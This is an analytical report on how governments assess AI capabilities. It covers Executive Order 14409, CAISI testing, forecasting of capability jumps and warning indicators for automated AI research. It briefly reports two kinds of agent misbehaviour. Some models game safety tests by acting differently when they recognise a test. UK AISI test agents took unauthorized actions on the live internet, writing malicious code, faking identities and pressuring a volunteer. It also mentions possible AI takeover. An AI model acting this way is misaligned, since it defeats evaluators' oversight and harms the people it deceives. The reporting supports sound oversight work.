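The institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, or roughly 61% of the available marks. They were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people work out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong.

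Making a weapon takes more than knowledge, so the institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how many people could succeed with the internet alone. If 20% could, using a model would raise the share to about 54%, but if only 2% could, it would raise it to about 9%.

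The institute used AI graders to score models' plans and checked a selection in a laboratory, but a novice with a feasible plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry it out. Models were also weaker at longer design tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble a complete design in the right order.

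The figures cover models released up to October 2025, and the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Models have progressed rapidly for more than a year since then, so analysts should treat its biology and chemistry scores as a historical baseline.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has tried to give government testers access to American models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

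Under the order, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. Because the 30 days are counted back from when the first partners get the model, they may end well before the public launch.

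Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but Trump postponed the signing when companies complained of overregulation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), said that a company can be labeled even if it declines to join the program, and that it can't see or contest the test behind the label.

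Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The order settled the dispute by giving the NSA the decision and Commerce a consulting role. That choice makes sense for hacking, because the NSA knows more than any civilian body about how states attack networks. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not meet it.

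### What has happened since the August deadline

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework for evaluating AI models was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration decided to give the details only to companies in the process. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it had still not published them as of October 13, and that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

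It is also unclear which companies have firmly committed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

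In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not name any company that had provided an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The six companies are probably taking part in the process, but the public evidence doesn't show that any of them has handed over a model through it.

Officials have also reviewed new models by other means. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing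 System* (2026) argues that these actions make the framework voluntary in name only. This fairly describes the pressure on companies, even though the order rules out licensing. The pressure makes companies less likely to refuse, but it also gives them a reason not to volunteer worrying results that could delay their products.

The White House left open-weight models out of the program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This is a serious omission, because developers can't withdraw these models after release. The government can still test Chinese open-weight models once they are public, as CAISI does, but it gets no advance notice. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

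Public reporting of test results has also become less certain. In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, officials told it to pause public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because its findings help researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment a month later, so the pause was not complete.

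### What testers can't see

The order's biggest gap is in models that companies don't release. It ties government access to a planned release, so a lab could use a powerful model internally for months before the 30 days began. If that model were speeding up the lab's research, the government might not learn about it until the company was ready to share the result. The order allows companies to come forward earlier but doesn't require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find some of the risks.

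Keeping tests secret stops developers from training a model on the questions and attackers from using them as a guide. But outsiders can't tell whether the questions are good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances assess the models, while the government keeps the final decision. This is a sensible compromise because the centers could catch mistakes without making the test public.

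Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes this behavior in both American and Chinese systems.

Analysts can't judge a threat from a test score alone, even an accurate one. A model's skill at programming shows that an army could use it to write software or analyze documents, but not that the army has installed it, connected it to useful data or trained anyone to rely on it. According to the think tank's report summarized by Huxiu, leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses have limited their deployment. Analysts would need evidence from contracts, exercises or intercepted messages to learn whether that has changed.

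To assess criminal use, analysts need to know who has the model, what they want and what obstacles they would face. UK AISI learned something about this by accident. In August it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during 10 of 122 test runs. One agent wrote malicious code, created fake identities to vouch for it and pressed a volunteer to accept it into a public software project. The attack failed because the volunteer checked and refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

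## Why sudden jumps in AI capability are hard to forecast

Tests can show what today's models do, but leaders also want to know what the next ones will do, and even skilled forecasters have often been badly surprised by that. People use the word "jump" for four different things.

The first is a real break in the trend, when progress speeds up, usually because someone has found a better method. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24% with a single model, OpenAI's o3. Forecasters could not have predicted that score by extending the earlier ones.

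An apparent jump in capability is often a smooth trend crossing a useful threshold. A model improves at the same pace as before, but one month it becomes good enough to do a job it had always failed at.

A jump can also be a hidden advance that a lab makes public. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately in a reasonable time. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), links to the paper, whose file name has the date September 23, almost two weeks before the release. Some specialists had heard rumors, and three of them rushed out a milestone result of their own first, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

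Finally, the forecaster may have made a mistake. In a 2022 tournament, a group of experienced forecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that any AI would score above 55% by 2024 on MATH, a test of competition math problems. Google's Minerva model had reached 50% around the time they answered. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) suggests that AI experts may have done better in that round simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

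Different causes of surprise call for different remedies. Better access to labs would reveal hidden advances, and better measurements would show when a threshold is near. Training analysts and checking their forecasts would prevent some mistakes. None of these would let analysts reliably predict a method that nobody has invented yet, so governments have to prepare for some sudden jumps without knowing when they will come.

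### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a task of 500 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with the same probability, and mistakes are independent, then:

probability of finishing = (reliability per step)^500

With 99% reliability per step, the agent finishes about 0.7% of the time, and with 99.9%, about 61%. Someone who tracked only how often it finished would think a useless agent had suddenly become a fairly good one.

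The table follows an invented agent whose error rate halves every six months:

| Month | Errors per step | Finishes a 20-step task | Finishes a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 90% | 8% |
| 12 | 0.25% | 95% | 29% |
| 18 | 0.125% | 98% | 54% |
| 24 | 0.0625% | 99% | 73% |

The error rate never changes abruptly, but an analyst who relied on the 20-step test would see scores level off in the second year and might report that progress was slowing, just as the long task became practical. Analysts would do better to track the error rate or how far the agent gets before it fails. The British and American testers used the second measure with Kimi K3, reporting the average step it reached in a simulated attack.

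Whether a threshold matters also depends on the user. A hospital wouldn't trust an agent that fails a quarter of the time, but a criminal gang with many targets could already use the agent from month six. Misuse can therefore become practical well before most legitimate uses do.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, partly because they can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors will do about as well as one that is 99.9% reliable on each step, so better checking alone could produce the whole jump. Mistakes also cluster. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start will probably fail however careful it is afterwards.

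### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a version of this problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but a version with 13 billion parameters did noticeably better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

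In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct sum is like the 500-step task, because every digit has to be right. When they scored the same kind of answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked much smoother. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

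That explained many of the sharp curves, but sudden jumps in capability could still be dangerous, because partial success can be worthless. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a hacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in an attack may gain nothing. The smooth measure helps forecasters only if they also know what level a real task requires.

Later work left the question partly open. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls below a certain point, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In the best cases this worked for models trained with about four times as much compute. That gives some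 useful warning, but developers can quadruple their compute fairly quickly. Much of the progress since then has also come from training models to reason and giving them tools, neither of which is included in curves based on model size.

### The record of AI forecasts

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest to predict AI progress on four tests, including MATH, on which the best score was then 6.9%. They recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, offered $5,000 in prizes for each question, and asked for probabilities as well as best guesses. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely.

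Google published that result on the day the question closed. If it had waited another day, the forecasters would have looked much better, although AI would have been no less capable. Such luck makes it risky to judge a forecaster on one question. But the contest's design doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at roughly the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The contest forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but slightly overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tricks.

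A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%. Forecasts made after the 2022 surprise were much more accurate, and the score fell near the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast distribution. People adapt quickly once they have seen a jump, but that does little to help analysts who have to warn about the first one.

A larger study by the Forecasting Research Institute produced similar results. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have an excellent record on questions about world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

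| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen. The four questions were also related, because one general improvement in models raises scores on all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would turn out as they did. Related forecasts are also a practical danger, because an agency that bases 20 AI forecasts on the same assumption about the pace of progress may get all 20 wrong together.

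The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply bad at imagining change. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

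Short-term forecasts of things that people already measure can be quite accurate. When 421 people, most of them fairly junior and many expecting rapid progress, predicted AI's results for 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. They did worse in two areas that matter for intelligence work, hacking and weapons. They predicted a score of 62% on the hacking test Cybench, but the actual score was 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but OpenAI did raise it. The combined annualized revenue of three leading labs was also higher than they expected, at $30.4 billion rather than $16 billion.

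### What happened in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest recent example of a surprise because everyone can see which problems are open. In November 2025 the institute published the first results from a new panel of AI experts, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and about a 20% chance by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems.

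OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The release of October 6 contained 372 huge results, by Aaronson's count. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

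There had been some warning. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner the night before the announcement, where another guest asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure of that, since AI had already proved a weaker statement about the same function. But it is easy to pick out the right clue afterwards, and few people would have predicted from this one that a proof would be announced the next day.

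Some AI results look like real breaks in the trend. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get bigger, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the best-known open question in computer science. Forecasts based on a specialist's ranking of which problems are hardest will be wrong when that ranking doesn't hold for AI.

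The reliability calculation may explain part of the rest. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No system could write that much without mistakes, but the checker rejects each faulty step and the model can try again. If this checking is why AI advanced so fast in mathematics, the gains should carry over best to other work with quick and reliable feedback. Hacking is an example, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an intrusion has worked, while a treaty negotiator gets no such signal. Williams raises a similar doubt, imagining a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

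The panel's question also shows how wording can make a forecast useless as a warning. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains why Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped design the study, gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He noticed that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. His forecast may well score well under the question's rules, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. A minister wants to know when a capability will exist, so an agency should ask about that and treat formal recognition as a separate question.

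### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American intelligence made a similar mistake about a much more dangerous technology. On July 1, 1949, the CIA estimated that the earliest the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust on September 3, but a CIA memorandum dated September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

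Analysts knew that the Soviet Union had a large bomb project and had taken German scientists to work on it. They also knew that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which the project needed to produce uranium metal.

They had to assume much of the rest. They thought a shortage of uranium ore would slow the project and doubted that Soviet industry could match the American wartime effort. They didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

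Knowing when the Soviet Union started its first reactor would have helped analysts a great deal in forecasting its first nuclear test. The United States had taken about 31 months to get from its first working reactor to its first test. The Soviet reactor started on December 25, 1946, and adding 31 months gives the end of July 1949, about a month before the actual test. Soviet progress was therefore no faster than American progress had been. The test date was mostly a secret that better intelligence collection might have revealed, and the surprise came from both a hidden advance and a forecasting error.

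Two of the same problems arise in forecasting AI. Analysts are still tempted to assume that a shortage will hold a rival back, though the shortage is now of chips rather than uranium. Many assumed this before DeepSeek's releases. A rival can also move faster by copying than by discovering everything for itself.

The comparison with the Soviet atomic bomb project is poor in other respects. By 1949 analysts knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly what it took to build one. Nobody has yet built an AI system that automates research, so analysts have no precedent for estimating how long it would take. An AI lab can also reach an important capability in small steps inside an ordinary data center, and may not recognize it straight away, whereas an atomic test was a single event that left radioactive dust in the air. The CIA was allowed to spy on the Soviet government's project, but it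 may not spy on the leading AI developers, because they are American companies.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most serious reason to expect shorter warning times is that AI can help build better AI. Labs already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze results. If this makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and helps even more. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes a well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI research ends up running 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI's help.

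A reader of the newsletter Interconnects set out the scenario's core argument. Labs might fully automate research engineering within a few years. Human researchers working without AI might then need about five more years to build a system that could do all of AI research. But they would have AI's help, and if it made them five times as fast on average, the work would take one year.

Even modest speed-ups in AI research shorten warning time. Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 months away at the usual pace. If research moves twice as fast, the government has nine months. If research starts at twice the usual pace and that pace doubles every six months, the government has about six months. That whole period could easily fall between two annual threat assessments. Faster research also increases the hidden lead of a lab that keeps a model to itself. At double speed, a four-month delay in disclosure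 would hide eight months of ordinary progress.

Several bottlenecks could weaken this feedback or stop it. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and an AI that has a hundred times as many ideas doesn't get a hundred times as many chips. Suppose coding and analysis take up 60% of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes up the other 40%. If AI does the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, then:

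overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.2

Even if coding and analysis took no time, the other 40% of the project's time would remain, so the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. New ideas may also get harder to find, and building more data centers takes years. On the other hand, the calculation treats the 40% as fixed. A good researcher would try to reduce it, and AI could do so by choosing better experiments and running fewer of them.

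The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly revised its dates as evidence came in. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an AI that would replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group left its forecasts almost unchanged and felt "somewhat more confident" in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

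That confidence lasted less than three months. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. One simple extrapolation gives late 2027, another gives mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's figure, gives February 2027.

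Others also moved their forecasts earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

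In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had earlier argued for timelines of several decades.

The forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
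|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

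The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It sets a demanding standard because the AI has to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The paper also predates most of the year's surprises.

Many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were reacting to the same METR estimate, so an analyst shouldn't count the revisions as several independent warnings. If that estimate is wrong, many of their dates are wrong too. Patel's revision is somewhat more independent because progress in mathematics was a major reason for it. The revisions also show that the dates are unstable. Since a careful group's forecast can move this much in three months, a minister should ask how wide the range of dates is before asking for a central estimate.

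### The case for steadier change

There is also good evidence that AI progress is fairly regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's training loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters. Ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 11%. Developers have relied on such scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, which would have been hard if progress were mostly accidental. But the laws only predict how well a model will predict text, so analysts can't use them to work out at what loss a model will become able to hack into a bank.

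METR's measure of task length, which works like the UK AI Security Institute's but covers software tasks, is closer to what governments care about. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* recounts METR's finding that this length had doubled about every seven months. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from one-hour to 16-hour tasks takes four doublings, or 28 months at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one. Progress at either rate is steady, but it would surprise someone who expected task length to grow by the same number of hours each year.

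Forecasters can also fall behind a steady trend. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel to predict how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

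The trend also has weaknesses as a guide to the future. In August, Lifland and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to handle to replace software engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upward.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve quickly but expect its effects to spread slowly, as electricity's did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Safety rules, old equipment and reluctant staff can similarly slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, banks and armies. On this view, leaders would usually have years between a new capability and its main effects.

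The argument that AI's effects will arrive slowly is strong for armies and economies but weaker for crime, because a hacker needs only the model and a target. The 2025 forecasting survey gives mixed evidence. Respondents expected Americans to worry about technology much more than they did, which fits slow effects, but they also underestimated the labs' revenue by almost half. Customers were evidently adopting AI faster than even enthusiasts had expected.

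### Planning without knowing the date

Governments can prepare without first deciding who is right. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) note that American officials could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those events might take. They conclude that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

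Scenarios can help if they vary the causes as well as the dates. The European think tank CFG built its scenarios much as climate researchers and oil companies do, starting with 25 factors that could shape AI's path. It worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise them during that time to keep up with events.

Planners can then work out which decisions actually depend on the forecast. For any measure, compare what it wastes if progress is steady with what it saves, after costs, if progress is fast:

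break-even probability = waste if steady ÷ (waste if steady + net saving if fast)

Suppose a program to help hospitals install software fixes faster would waste $1 billion if AI progress is steady and save $9 billion if it is fast. The program is worth starting if the chance of fast progress is above 10%. Erdil's 20% and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% refer to slightly different events, but both are well above 10%, so officials who believe either forecast should start the program. Now suppose an emergency plan to move essential services off vulnerable networks would waste $10 billion if progress is steady and save $15 billion if it is fast. That plan is worth carrying out only if the chance of fast progress is above 40%. Erdil's forecast is below that threshold and most of the AI Futures Project's range is above it, so the government has a good reason to pay for better evidence.

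Many sensible preparations are of the first kind. A government can fix old software, rehearse what it would do if a lab reported a dangerous capability, and draft emergency rules. It can also split an expensive measure into stages. In the second example, officials could spend a small part of the money now on designs and contracts, so the rest of the plan would take three months instead of a year. If research is speeding up, the nine months saved may be more valuable than a better estimate of the date.

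## Choosing warning indicators and setting thresholds

A government that prepares in stages has to know when to start the next one. A forecast that can shift by a year within three months is a poor trigger, so analysts can use indicators instead. They choose observable events or measurements that would make a given future more or less likely, and decide in advance what they will conclude if one appears. Otherwise they can too easily explain away each worrying sign as it arrives.

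Kritz (2024), writing for American Military University, gives most of the credit for the idea of warning indicators to Cynthia Grabo of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who spent much of the Cold War watching for signs of a Soviet attack. Grabo started with the attack and worked backwards to what the attacker would have to do first. An army that is about to invade needs fuel, ammunition and field hospitals near the border. It may need all of these for a large exercise too, so the best signs are ones that an exercise wouldn't produce, such as large supplies of blood, which troops on exercise rarely need. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved supplies of blood close to Ukraine.

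### Working backwards from automated AI research

The scenario "AI automates most AI research" is too vague to watch for, so analysts would first define it more precisely. One usable definition is that AI systems at a leading lab choose, run and interpret more than half of the experiments behind its next model.

Next, analysts list what must happen before the outcome they are watching for. AI has to write reliable research code, run experiments for days without help, and pick experiments worth running. The lab has to give these systems a large share of its chips, and its researchers have to spend more time reviewing work than doing it.

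Each step may leave signs. A good sign is observable, appears early, and is much more likely in this future than in others. Buying more chips fails the last test, since a lab would do that anyway. The consultancy Proactive Worldwide (2019) gives its lowest rating for timing to signs that appear less than a week before the event or during it, which would include a lab's press release. Early signs are especially valuable for technology because it may be too late to shape how people use a new capability once it is out (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, 2026).

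The analysts then set a threshold for each indicator, name someone to collect the evidence, and fix a date for review. A threshold must be measurable, such as "progress per unit of compute has run at twice its earlier rate for six months" rather than "progress is speeding up". Reviews matter because indicators can stop being useful. For example, a test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

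A short list for this future might look like this:

| Indicator | Visibility from outside | Diagnostic value | Ease of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Low | High | High, because only the lab has the figures |
| Progress per unit of compute | Medium for released models, low for others | High | Medium, because a lab can hold back its best model |
| A lab stops publishing | High | Low | High, because a lab can keep publishing minor work |
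| Tighter security | Medium | Low | Medium, because new guards are easier to hide than new buildings |
| Best models kept internal | Low | Medium | High, because a lab needn't disclose that a model exists |

The ratings are rough, but they show the main difficulty, which is that the most informative signs are the hardest to see.

The share of research done by AI is almost the same thing as the event that analysts want warning of, but outsiders have to rely on substitutes. One is the volume of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is only part of research, and AI may write longer code than people do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output,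 though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Staff surveys are another substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found it weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. An agency should know both before it uses a figure from such a survey.

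Progress per unit of compute separates better research from bigger budgets, but it doesn't distinguish AI's contribution from that of new hires. Analysts should therefore read it together with the share of research done by AI.

The other three signs have ordinary explanations. Secrecy about methods is already routine, a lab may tighten security after a theft, and it may keep a model internal because the model is unsafe or too expensive to run for customers. Seeing all three at one lab in the same month would be more significant, but a single theft could also explain them.

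### Two published proposals

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar monitoring. It recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for frontier systems. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to observe than anything in the table, but they show how much a lab could do, not whether AI is doing the lab's research. CNAS also divides the contest between the United States and China into phases, from both pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. That is a good reason to set several graded thresholds instead of a single threshold for AGI.

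The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) is closer to Grabo's method. It came out of a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The federation suggests defining advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, and pairing each definition with observable signposts. Participants also wanted agencies to watch for more bioweapons activity as AI improves, but that activity would be a sign of the harm itself, so the warning might come late.

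The federation's proposal is the better starting point because it begins with the capability that matters. It also suggests secure channels for companies to report worrying developments without fear of unclear or punitive responses. These reports could provide figures that outsiders can't see. An agency would still have to set the numerical thresholds and deadlines, and decide who collects the information.

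### Why more data may not help

In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs around them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu where ships lay in the harbor. But Tokyo was asking about other ports too, and plenty of evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter concluded that the analysts had enough signals but couldn't pick them out until the attack made clear which ones mattered.

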